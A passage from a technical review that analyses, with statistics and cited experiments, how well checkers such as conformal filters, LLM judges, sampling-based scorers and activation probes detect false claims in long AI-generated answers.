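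Their remedy is to predict from the prompt how strict the cutoff needs to be, then calibrate the adjusted scores on separate data. The average guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor. At the 80% target, this adaptive filter brought Gemma's results to between 78% and 81%, and the average distance from the target fell from 6.45 to 0.85 points. For Mistral 7B, the distance fell from 3.60 to 0.87 points at the 80% target and from 1.87 to 0.59 at a 95% target. But at the 80% target the filter still deleted about 81% of Gemma's correct claims and 82% of Mistral's, almost the same as before, and kept an average of 4.8 claims per prompt for Gemma and 3.7 for Mistral.

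Cherian and colleagues had already published a different remedy, in which the guarantee holds separately for each group of prompts that the user names in advance. When they tested it on biographies, the original method's error rate varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Their method kept fewer claims about obscure people, so its error rate matched the guaranteed rate for both famous and obscure subjects.

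In their medical experiment, the cutoff also depended on the number of characters in the answer. In theory, this makes failures uncorrelated with length, which would largely correct the imbalance between 2% and 18% in the earlier example. But it also makes long answers lose more true claims.

### Empty and unhelpful answers

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested filtering on systems that search up to three times before answering, with each search building on the last. They used two language models and three sets of 60 questions, half for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Without a filter, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported by evidence. With a filter set to a 95% target, this rose to between 95.8%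 and 97.2%, but the filter kept only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the question sets.

| Questions | Target | Claims kept | Answers that aren't empty | Fully supported among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 45% | 65% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 20% | 32% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 4% | 10% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 81% | 93% | 81% |
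| TriviaQA | 90% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 31% | 48% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, stricter targets left more answers empty but barely improved the reliability of the rest. At the 95% target, a non-empty answer still had a 28% chance of containing an unsupported claim.

The small calibration sets are part of the problem. With 30 answers and a 95% target, the rule picks the highest of the 30 cutoffs, so one high-scoring false claim can lead it to remove every claim from most new answers. The scores probably contribute too, because they measure how closely a claim's wording matches a retrieved document relevant to the question, and a claim with the wrong dose could match almost as well as one with the right dose.

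Cherian and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee in order to delete fewer claims, choosing it for each prompt so that the filter keeps at least 70% of the claims in most answers. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly everything, while a 63% guarantee preserved almost the whole answer. Across their medical questions, the guarantees ranged from 50% to 85% and were well calibrated, meaning that answers with a 70% guarantee were free of false claims about 70% of the time. This method would help less with long answers. If an answer has ten false claims and μ = 2, a filter that keeps 76% of the true claims removes all the false ones only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time.

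Another way to keep more claims is to train better scores. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four existing scores, which raised the average share of medical claims kept at a 90% guarantee from 24% to 39%.

*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) trains the scores used to filter step-by-step reasoning. It builds on *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), which keeps a step only if it also keeps the earlier steps on which it depends. With hand-designed scores, the 2025 method removed up to 60% of true claims at strict targets. The 2026 method replaces yes-or-no decisions with smooth approximations during training, so that a program can adjust the scores to keep more true claims. It uses the original procedure for testing, which preserves the guarantee. At targets between 90%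 and 99%, the trained scores kept up to 141% more claims on 202 maths problems and up to 61% more on FELM, a set of 710 problems from four fields. The maths solutions averaged only 7.3 claims, and 81% of them had no errors before filtering.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or beat much larger language models at scoring claims, with less than a hundredth of the computation. They recommend reporting how many filtered answers aren't empty, and how many of those contain no false claims. They also point out that filtering can't supply necessary information that the original answer lacked.

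None of these experiments deliberately varied answer length, so they don't test the predicted loss of true claims. Scores that better separate true claims from false ones could offset some of this loss, but the separation would have to keep growing with the number of false claims.

### Errors in the calibration labels

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration labels are right. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their own data because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. Larger studies usually use language models to label claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against human judgements on 40 claims and got an F1 of 0.898. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o had labelled a correct claim as incorrect.

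Such mistakes only make the filter stricter, but in long answers they can make it delete most of the true claims. Suppose that all the claims are true and the labeller wrongly marks a random 2% of them as false. To meet a 10% target on these labels, the filter can keep about 52% of the claims in a ten-claim answer but only 5% in a 100-claim answer.

The guarantee is weaker if the labeller marks false claims as true. If the labeller misses a random fifth of the false claims in answers with many errors, the real failure rate at a 10% target is about 12%. The rate would be higher if the labeller tended to miss convincing false claims that also get high confidence scores.

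### Changed prompts and models

Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of answers without a false claim could then fall below the target, especially with strict targets and on maths problems. With some scores, the filter still seemed to meet the target for one model, but it deleted many true claims, and these scores behaved differently with other models.

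In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. The share of answers free of false claims after filtering dropped sharply. The earlier calculation predicts this drop when new answers contain more false claims than the calibration answers, whether because the new answers are longer or the model is less accurate.

One response is to add similar false claims to the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues found that the filter met its target again once they had added enough, though it left many more answers empty, and that it still fell far short of the target if they added too few. Cherian and colleagues can extend their guarantee to cover changes in the mix of prompts, but only the kinds of change that the user specifies in advance.

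## Experiments in which the errors are known in advance

Researchers can measure a checker's power only on texts in which they know where the false claims are. With ordinary answers, annotators have to find the errors first. If both the annotators and the checker overlook an error, it isn't counted as a miss, and the checker's power looks higher than it is. Planting errors avoids this problem. For example, a researcher can change one dose in a correct report and run the checker on both copies. Over many reports, the checker's power is the share of altered copies it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of originals it flags.

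This works only if the original texts are free of errors, and often they aren't. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Lovering and colleagues had experts insert inconsistencies into long technical documents. The best model found 64% of them. Models also flagged unaltered passages, and reviewers judged that a large majority of those flags identified real errors in the source papers.

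Planted errors may also differ from the ones that language models make. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorts 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Of these, 49 fixed a wrong character with the same pronunciation, a number with the wrong order of magnitude, or a wrong unit. Only one of 620 false answers from two collections of model errors contained a mistake of these kinds, although researchers had deliberately induced 375 of the 620. By this count, the tenfold overdose in the medicine report is more typical of a person than of a language model. Another 30 of the Nikkei corrections affected whole phrases, so a test that swaps single words would leave such errors out.

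Swapped words can be hard to find. When Iwamoto and colleagues swapped words in newspaper articles, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of only 52% at marking the swapped words without looking anything up.

### One key fact changed

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how common measures change when the most important fact in an answer is false. They had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 queries from six datasets, then make two altered copies of each answer, one with the key fact falsified and one with it left out. They call the resulting dataset VITALERRORS.

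One question is which tribe Geronimo led. The original answer is Apache, and the falsified copy changes this to Sioux. But the rest of the sentence still places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache, so a checker could notice the contradiction without knowing any history. Iwamoto and colleagues avoided such clues by replacing a word everywhere it appeared.

GPT-4o also labelled some claims in each answer as vital to the query, without considering whether they were true. The table compares the original answers with the falsified copies. Single-answer questions have one correct answer, while open-ended ones might ask for a biography.

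| Measure | Single-answer, original | Single-answer, falsified | Open-ended, original | Open-ended, falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 76.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 48.7% | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 89.5% | 52.7% | 73.8% |

FActScore fell by only 6.0 points in the first group of answers and 4.8 in the second. The answers averaged about 22 and 29 claims, so one claim is worth about 4.5 and 3.4 points. The drops therefore correspond to about 1.3 and 1.4 extra unsupported claims per answer, roughly what one would expect if the checker detected most of the changed facts. The score moved so little because it averages over all the claims in an answer. In an answer with 100 claims, the same change would lower it by about 1.3 points.

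Wanner and colleagues also computed FActScore over only the first n claims of each answer. In the falsified copies, the score started at around 60%, because the key fact usually comes early, and rose as n increased. The verdicts on the early claims stayed the same, so the score rose only because the added claims diluted the early errors.

Counting only vital claims makes the score more sensitive. The share of these claims with support fell by 24 points in single-answer replies, which have four or five vital claims, but by only 7 points in open-ended replies, which have more than eleven. The score also depends on which claims the labelling model marks as vital. If someone asks for a general description of a medicine and the model doesn't mark the maximum dose as vital, a wrong dose doesn't affect the score.

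### Half of the unaltered answers raised a flag

The any-error verdict limited to vital claims (last row of the table) has the highest detection rates, but it also flagged 45.0% and 52.7% of the unaltered answers. Some of these flags must be false alarms, but others must be correct, because GPT-4o wrote the originals without any documents and would have got some questions wrong.

The averages give some indication of the cause. In the flagged single-answer originals, the checker rejected about 60% of the vital claims on average (27.2% divided by 45.0%, assuming that the published shares are averages over answers). If all the originals were correct and the checker rejected vital claims at random, it would have to reject about 13% of them to flag 45% of the answers, and the rejected share in the flagged answers would be only about 29%. For open-ended questions, the observed share is about 33%,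 while random mistakes would give about 12%.

The unsupported claims come in groups, so isolated mistakes by the checker are probably not the main cause. Groups would appear if GPT-4o had the main point wrong, but also if the documents supplied for a question didn't cover the answer. Wanner and colleagues warn that poor reference material can cause false positives. People would have to check the originals to tell how many flags have each cause.

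Two extreme assumptions about the flags on original answers give a range for how good the verdict is. If all of these flags were correct, only the unflagged originals can be used to test it. Falsifying the key fact in these led to a flag in about 81% of cases on single-answer questions and 45% on open-ended ones, assuming that it never removed an existing flag. If all the flags on originals were false alarms, the verdict separates original from falsified answers by only about 1.4 standard deviations on single-answer questions and 0.6 on open-ended ones. Assuming the usual normal distributions, a version with a 5% false alarm rate would then catch about 40% and 14% of the falsified answers, respectively.

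The copies with the key fact left out confirm that checking only the claims an answer makes can miss an omission. FActScore was almost the same for these copies as for the originals (82.8% and 83.6%), and the verdict on vital claims raised fewer flags than it did for the originals.

### Reading more text at once

Longer text can reduce power in two ways. In statistical dilution, described earlier, a false claim looks as suspicious as it would in a short text, but the combined result hides it or it falls short of a stricter cutoff. In reading loss, a language model examines a false claim less well because it has to read a lot of other text at the same time. Splitting the text can fix reading loss, but it worsens dilution by creating more scores to combine.

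Suppose a 20-page paper has one error, and a judge reading only the faulty page gives it a suspicion score with a separation of μ = 3. With a Bonferroni correction over 20 pages, the judge catches the error about 58% of the time. A judge reading the whole paper at once needs no correction, and catches the error equally often at the same 5% false alarm rate with a separation of about 1.8. Splitting the paper is therefore worthwhile if reading it whole would reduce the separation below 1.8.

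*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on reading loss. Its benchmark, SPOT, contains 83 scientific papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged in a correction or retraction. The errors were already in the papers rather than planted for the benchmark, and their locations are known. The papers average about 12,900 tokens (words or word fragments) and 17.5 images, and 76 of them have only one known error. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are out of date, but comparisons between conditions are still useful.

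Son and colleagues gave five models either the whole paper or only the page with the error. They used 36 cases, leaving out mathematical errors and errors that span several sections.

| Model | Change in share of errors found, page only | Change in share of reports that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.5 points | +4.7 points |
| o3 | +8.5 points | +3.7 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.2 points | +1.6 points |
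| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | +2.1 points | +2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −0.1 points | −0.4 points |

With 36 cases, 13.5 points is about five errors and 2 points is less than one, so only the top two rows suggest a real gain. The test also makes splitting look better than it would be in practice, because a user doesn't know which page contains the error. With a 5% false alarm rate per page, someone who checked all 20 pages of a flawless paper would get at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

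Extra material can help a model find errors. For 48 errors that a reader can find without the figures, removing all images lowered the share that o3 found from 34.6% to 25.7% and the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro found from 13.7% to 6.9%, which suggests that these two models had used the figures to understand the text. GPT-4.1, however, improved from 0.5% to 8.4% when the images were removed.

Reading a text again can catch some errors that were missed the first time. A single run of o3 found 18.4% of SPOT's errors on average, and four runs together found 37.8%. If every error had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run, four runs would have found about 56%, so some errors are much harder to find than others. Each additional run also produces more wrong reports.

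The detection rate also depends on the instructions. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on manuscripts with 145 verified errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when the prompt asked for verification. An ordinary review therefore understates how well a holistic judge can detect errors, although the models still missed more than three quarters of them with the verification prompt.

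### Why scores fall in longer documents

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, reports some of the largest differences in performance by document length. F1 was 58% to 60% for two kinds of short research report, 39% for insurance contracts, and 9.5% to 17% for company bylaws and prospectuses, the longest documents.

Much of this drop could occur even if the checker read long documents as well as short ones. The checker described earlier catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If only one claim is false, its expected counts of right and wrong flags give an F1 of about 46% with 100 claims but 8% with 1,000, because the longer document has more true claims to flag by mistake.

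The document types also differ in more than length. A bond prospectus is harder to understand than a short stock report, and its errors may be less obvious. The score on regulatory documents was 50%, which the benchmark attributes to overlap with the models' training data. A fair test of the effect of length would have to compare longer and shorter versions of the same document.

### An audit with invented findings

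Parekh and colleagues planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typo, a change that reversed the meaning of a statement (such as "improvements" to "deteriorations"), and an absurd substitution (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

| Papers given at once | Papers in total | Errors found | Share | 95% interval |
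|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| 8 | 48 | 4 of 144 | 2.8% | 1.1% to 6.9% |

The first two results are too uncertain to tell apart. The drop in the last row is far too large to be chance, but length alone is unlikely to explain it. In the batch of seven papers, 15 of the 21 errors were found, compared with only three of nine in the batch of three. Going from seven papers to eight shouldn't reduce the rate from 71% to 3%.

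More likely, the model never read most of the papers. In every condition it received web links and had to fetch the documents itself. With eight links, it reported errors that appear in none of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", and gave page numbers and supposed original wording for them. In one paper it reported "disco dance" where the planted phrase was "volcano dance", so it may have seen fragments. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish the effect of failed downloads from that of too much text. They also tested only one model, with one scored run per condition.

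The experiment reveals a kind of false alarm that the statistical models leave out. In those models, every flag belongs to a claim in the text, but a holistic judge can invent both the claim and the error. A program can easily catch this by searching the document for the quoted words and rejecting any finding whose quote doesn't appear. A checker that scores a fixed list of extracted claims can't invent findings like this unless the extraction step makes up a claim.

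In the two smaller conditions, the model found nine of the 12 absurd phrases but only six of the 12 typos and six of the 12 reversed statements. These samples are too small to establish a difference, but in the manuscript tests neither model found any reversed trends when asked for an ordinary review. A test built from absurd phrases may therefore overestimate how well a model detects a plausible error, such as a wrong dose.

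### Judging the parts or the whole

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares holistic judges with judges that see one part at a time. It uses material from deep research agents, AI systems that search for sources and write long reports. A language model introduced one fault into each of 472 items, of which 200 were reports and the rest were records of the agents' reasoning or tool use. Two annotators confirmed that the altered version contained the fault and the original did not. A judge succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher than the altered version.

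These are the results for reports when the judges used a detailed scoring guide.

| Judge | Whole report | One passage at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% |

Judging by passage was better in every comparison, with or without the guide, for both the reports and the agents' records, but without the guide GPT-5.4 gained only 2.8 points on reports.

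A tie counts as a failure, so a judge can succeed less than 50% of the time without doing worse than guessing. Ties are common when a model scores texts one at a time, as *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) found. On a scale of 1 to 5, one altered sentence in a long report may not change the score even if the judge notices it. Some of the advantage of judging by passage may arise because the same error is a larger part of a passage and so more likely to change the score.

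The comparison also doesn't test the search for the fault. In the published prompts for the agents' reasoning, the part-by-part judge sees the earlier steps and scores one selected step, either the altered one or its original. A judge checking a real report would have to score every passage without a clean copy, and some sound passages would look worse than the faulty one. The results show that a fault is easier to recognize when the judge scores only the step that contains it, but they don't show how often a check of the whole report would catch a fault at a fixed false alarm rate.

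The advantage also depended on the type of fault. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging the parts worked better for faults visible in one place, such as missing evidence for a claim, clumsy wording or an agent repeating the same search. Judging the whole worked better for passages that had drifted off topic and for reflections that added nothing to an agent's search. In one altered report on how institutions affect digital education in Ethiopia, a sentence about institutional readiness became an equally fluent one about the design of learning software, so a reader would notice the fault only by comparing the sentence with the question.

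Each type of fault had at most 40 examples, so the differences between types are uncertain. Only 29 of the 200 altered reports contained a fabricated fact, such as "selenite" instead of "selenate" in a statement about fertilizer. Most of the benchmark covers other weaknesses.

### What decides whether splitting helps

Zhang's comparison of claim-by-claim and holistic judging shows how much the results depend on what counts as a fault. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, the gap between the two methods was even larger for partly supported answers than it was overall. Holistic judging was ahead on these answers by 14.5 points with Opus 4.6, 19 with Sonnet 4.6, 30.5 with GPT-4.1 and 33 with Gemini Flash Lite. But they contained omissions rather than planted falsehoods, so a judge could confirm every claim and still give the wrong label.

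On TruthfulQA, the dataset with common misconceptions, claim-by-claim judging was 1 to 6 points more accurate on the false answers. This is closer to the problem of detecting the wrong dose.

Zhang also tried splitting the reference instead of the answer and checking whether the answer covered each part. On ASQA, this was 12.5 to 21 points more accurate than holistic judging with all three models tested. So the poor results on incomplete answers came from splitting the answer, which didn't contain the missing information, rather than from splitting itself.

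Labels also mattered in a small check of 60 answers, which Zhang relabelled by hand. Zhang accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers as "supported" because they were factually correct. With these labels, claim-by-claim judging beat holistic judging for all three models, but only by one or two answers.

The two studies tested different kinds of omission, which would explain why their results seem to conflict. In *Time to REFLECT*, where judging by passage was better at noticing incomplete coverage, the altering model had compressed a passage and removed its explanation, which left the passage itself visibly thin. In Zhang's test, nothing in the remaining claims showed that half was missing.

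It matters whether a checker can detect a false claim from the claim and its evidence alone. A wrong maximum dose can usually be detected this way, because a reference book contradicts it directly. So can a dose that is wrong only for patients with kidney disease, as long as the extracted claim still mentions the kidney disease. If two pages give different doses and no source settles which is right, the checker has to compare the pages.

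### One error at many lengths

None of the experiments so far varies only the length of the text. Huang and colleagues came closest with a test of reward models, which score or rank responses so that developers can train other models. They embedded a specific factual or safety error at different positions in responses of different lengths.

GPT-4o, used as a reward model that writes its judgement as text, generally became less accurate as responses got longer, and the position of the error also mattered. Classifiers, which are reward models that output a score directly, were much less sensitive to length. This suggests that reading loss depends on the judge and isn't an unavoidable effect of long text. But reward models don't raise alarms, so their accuracy doesn't measure detection power at a known false alarm rate. The test also didn't include claim-level checkers.

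The missing experiment would start with answers of about 400 claims each, all of which people had confirmed to be true, and make shorter versions with 100 and 25 claims. Researchers would plant the same false claim in all three versions of an answer, at varying positions, and keep a clean copy of each. They would then run a holistic judge and a claim-level checker, combining the checker's claim scores by average, by worst score or by higher criticism. They would use clean answers of each length to set cutoffs that gave every method a 5% false alarm rate.

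If μ stays the same at every length, the average and the Bonferroni test should both lose power as calculated earlier. The planted claim's own suspicion score would help show why detection falls with length. If the score stays the same, the cause is dilution, but if it also falls, the checker is examining the claim less well.

In a second set of answers, 1% of the claims in each answer should be made false, instead of exactly one claim. This would test the prediction that power rises with length when the error rate is fixed.

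The main obstacle is the work of verifying the answers. With μ = 3, the Bonferroni test should have a power of 39% at 100 claims and 25% at 400. To distinguish these two values reliably, researchers would need about 170 altered answers at each length if the groups were independent. For answers of 400 claims, that means checking 68,000 claims by hand. Using the same answers at every length should reduce the number needed, and researchers could also assemble long answers from a smaller stock of verified passages. But answers that share passages would not be independent, so the results would be less certain than those from the same number of independent answers.

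## Studies of errors that models make unprompted

When a researcher changes a dose in a model's report, the model will usually still give the right dose if asked again, so comparing the two doses exposes the change. But the model may repeat its own mistake every time it answers. Results on planted errors can therefore overstate how well a checker works in practice, and several studies have tested checkers on errors that models made unprompted.

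### Comparing an answer with fresh answers

Bouchard and colleagues compared many checkers that use no outside evidence. Five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick) wrote biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, each model wrote one answer to be checked and ten more for comparison. The answers averaged 22 to 32 claims.

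The scorer that did best overall is also one of the simplest. A small model estimates how likely each fresh answer is to entail, or imply, the claim, and the formula from the first section averages these estimates.

More complicated scorers barely improved on this. Some build a graph that links each claim to the answers that entail it, then measure how central the claim is in that graph. These graph-based scorers did better in most of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.01 on the main measure, and they needed about three times as many comparisons.

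Turning each claim into a question and asking the model that question several times worked much worse. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the obvious question is what her profession was, but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model can give a different correct answer each time. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) had more success with questions in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, which adapted 19 uncertainty scores to long answers. Asking a new question about each claim worked better than reusing the original prompt, and averaging over five questions usually helped further. Even so, the scores separated right from wrong less well in long answers than on trivia questions.

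### From AUROC to separation

Bouchard and colleagues mainly measure performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect checker gives 1. The best claim-level AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 across combinations of model and dataset. When the checkers scored whole sentences, the best AUROC for any combination was 0.716.

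Suppose that the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The difference between two random scores then has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(μ/√2), or μ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

An AUROC of 0.80 means a separation (μ) of about 1.2, and 0.67 means about 0.6. Both are far below the 3.0 or so needed in theory to detect one false claim among 100. With μ = 1.2, a single false claim exceeds the Bonferroni cutoff for 100 claims only about 2% of the time.

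The bell curves are an assumption, but they fit one result closely. Deleting the less trusted half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%, and bell curves with μ = 1.2 predict 89%. This supports the conversion for the middle of the distribution, but not for the extreme scores that matter most in a long answer.

A weak checker can still detect errors if there are enough of them. According to the detection boundary, μ = 1.2 is enough once about five claims in 100 are false. This is a very rough guide, because it relies on all the assumptions of the sparse mixture model and on infinitely long answers. With 100 claims and a 5% false alarm rate, the plain average would detect five such errors only 15% of the time. There would have to be about 21 errors for it to detect them 80% of the time.

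Between 21% and 35% of the claims in Bouchard and colleagues' data were false, so errors were not rare. The results show how well the scorers rank claims. We can use that to estimate how they would perform if one claim in 100 were false, but nobody observed this directly.

Collecting more fresh answers is unlikely to close the gap. If all the noise came from which answers the model happened to write, using five answers instead of ten would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.72. The actual difference was usually less than 0.01. Resampling can't remove most of the remaining noise, such as false claims that the model makes consistently.

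A true claim can also get a confidence near zero because none of the ten fresh answers mentioned it. Together, those answers contained two to three times as many different claims as the original answer, so they varied a lot in what they mentioned. Such omissions could easily make near-zero scores too common among true claims for a Bonferroni alarm over 100 claims to work.

The separation may be somewhat larger than these figures suggest, because some of the labels are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each claim by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia article, so a true claim that the article didn't support counted as false. GPT-4o agreed with about 90% of a sample of these labels, but it applied the same rule, so this check couldn't detect true claims that were missing from the article. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that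 FActScore, which also relies on one Wikipedia page, agreed with people who could search the whole internet on only 70% of 786 facts. If a random fifth of the claims labelled false were actually true, a measured AUROC of 0.80 would correspond to a real one of 0.875 and a separation of 1.6.

### Why the minimum score looked bad

Bouchard and colleagues also combined the claim scores into one score per answer and measured how well it correlated with the share of correct claims. With a plain average, the best scorers reached correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 on biographies. Using the minimum (the worst-claim score) instead lowered correlations by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

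The target here was the average factuality of the answer, so this result is consistent with the theory, in which the worst-claim score is the better way to detect a single error. Suppose one medicine report has a single glaring error among 100 claims and another has 30 errors that are hard to spot. The worst-claim score will probably rank the first report as worse, and the average score will probably rank the second as worse. The average correctly ranks the reports by their share of false claims, but both reports contain an error, and the worst-claim score is more likely to catch the one in the first.

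The experiment couldn't have shown which method is better at detecting whether an answer contains any error, because almost every answer contained one. GPT-4o's biographies were the most accurate set, with about 24 claims each and 79% of claims correct. If errors were independent, about one in 300 of these biographies would be entirely correct. Bouchard and colleagues note that the minimum may be preferable in high-risk uses, where flagging any unsupported claim matters more than estimating the average.

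### Reading the model's internal activations

A checker with access to the model can look for signs of error in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to do this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of each token's activations near the end of the network and converts it to a probability that the token belongs to a made-up name, date, citation or similar item. An item's score is the highest probability among its tokens. For a stronger version, the LoRA probe, they also trained small additions to the model's earlier layers.

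The probes run while the model writes, so they add almost no computation per claim. Here are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the probes and for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

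The medical prompts were not in the training data, so the result is not limited to the kinds of question in that data. Probes also worked on text from other models, with AUROCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

For long answers, the LoRA probe's AUROC corresponds to a separation of about 1.9. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probe found 71% to 72% of the hallucinated items, which implies nearly the same separation. But a Bonferroni correction for 100 items requires a much lower false positive rate, 0.05%.

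On trivia the separation is about 3.0, which would give some power to detect a single error. The drop to 1.9 on long answers is not due to length alone, because the two tests also cover different topics, but it does show that results on short questions are a poor guide to long answers. Probes trained only on trivia also scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

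These probes look for false items rather than false claims. If a report names a real medicine and a real disease but wrongly says that one treats the other, there may be no made-up item to detect. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although their labels sometimes cover longer phrases when an error isn't confined to one item.

### Searching for evidence

Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, itself a checker that retrieves evidence, produced the labels for training and testing the probes. Obeso and colleagues tested it by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items, a separation of about 1.9.

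If Claude made random mistakes at these rates on the models' real answers, even a perfect detector would score at most about 0.82 against Claude's labels. The LoRA probes scored up to 0.91. Either Claude labels real answers more accurately than it did in the test, or the probes have learned to reproduce some of its mistakes and perform worse than their scores suggest.

Zhao and colleagues built a checker, BAFE, that compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and runs a web search only if the page doesn't support it. BAFE agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims, compared with 84% for SAFE, and cost about a seventh as much. It is hard to tell from these figures how well either checker separates true claims from false ones, because agreement also depends on how many of the claims are false. If 90.5% were true, the share BAFE measured in GPT-4o's 500-word biographies, a checker that approved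 every claim would agree with people 90.5% of the time, more often than either BAFE or SAFE did.

Bouchard and colleagues' test of cutoffs has a similar weakness. They chose the cutoff with the best F1 on one dataset and found that it worked almost as well on the other. For Llama 4's descriptions of elements, laws, nerves and mountains, the best F1 was about 0.84, but approving every claim would give about 0.85, because 73% of the claims were correct. A cutoff that flags almost no claims transfers easily between datasets but is useless for finding rare errors.

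A newer result, from Claude Opus 4.7 on the authentic peer reviews in *HalluPeer*, is much better and implies a separation of about 3.8. The model detected 85% of only 20 hallucinations, so its real detection rate could be as low as 62%. Even then, the separation would be about 3.0 if the false positive rate is accurate.

The next table uses the same bell curves to convert these results to an answer with 100 claims, one of them false. The last column is for a reader who doesn't need an alarm and looks up the 20 most suspicious claims.

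| Checker and test | Measured result | Separation | Lone error passes Bonferroni cutoff | Lone error is in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers, weakest setting | AUROC 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 41% |
| Fresh answers, best setting | AUROC 0.80 | 1.2 | 2% | 64% |
| Linear probe, long answers | AUROC 0.87 | 1.6 | 4% | 77% |
| LoRA probe, long answers | AUROC 0.90–0.91 | 1.9 | 8% | 84% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search, planted errors | 81% caught, 16% wrongly flagged | 1.9 | 8% | 85% |
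| LoRA probe, short trivia answers | AUROC 0.98 | 3.0 | 38% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, peer reviews | 85% caught, 0.3% wrongly flagged | 3.8 | 69% | over 99% |

None of the 2025 checkers reached a separation of 3 on long text, but they could still save a reader work. A LoRA probe would put the wrong dose among the 20 most suspicious claims in the medicine report about 84% of the time, but it would almost never single it out.

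### What AUROC leaves out

The conversion depends heavily on the assumption that all false claims look equally suspicious. Imagine a checker that identifies 40% of false claims with certainty, for instance because a web page contradicts them, and guesses about the rest. Its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, lower than that of the best fresh-answer scorer. If a text contained a single false claim, this checker would catch it 40% of the time, regardless of the text's length. The bell-curve assumption would put that figure at about 0.5% for a text of 100 claims.

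AUROC averages over all cutoffs, but only the strictest ones matter in a long answer. Two checkers with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of the false claims at those cutoffs. A checker that searches for evidence is probably closer to the 40% example than one that compares fresh answers, because a contradiction in a reference book is far stronger evidence of an error than a detail missing from ten other answers. Researchers could settle this by reporting how many false claims a checker catches when it wrongly flags only 0.1% or 0.05% of true ones. They would need thousands of true claims with reliable labels.

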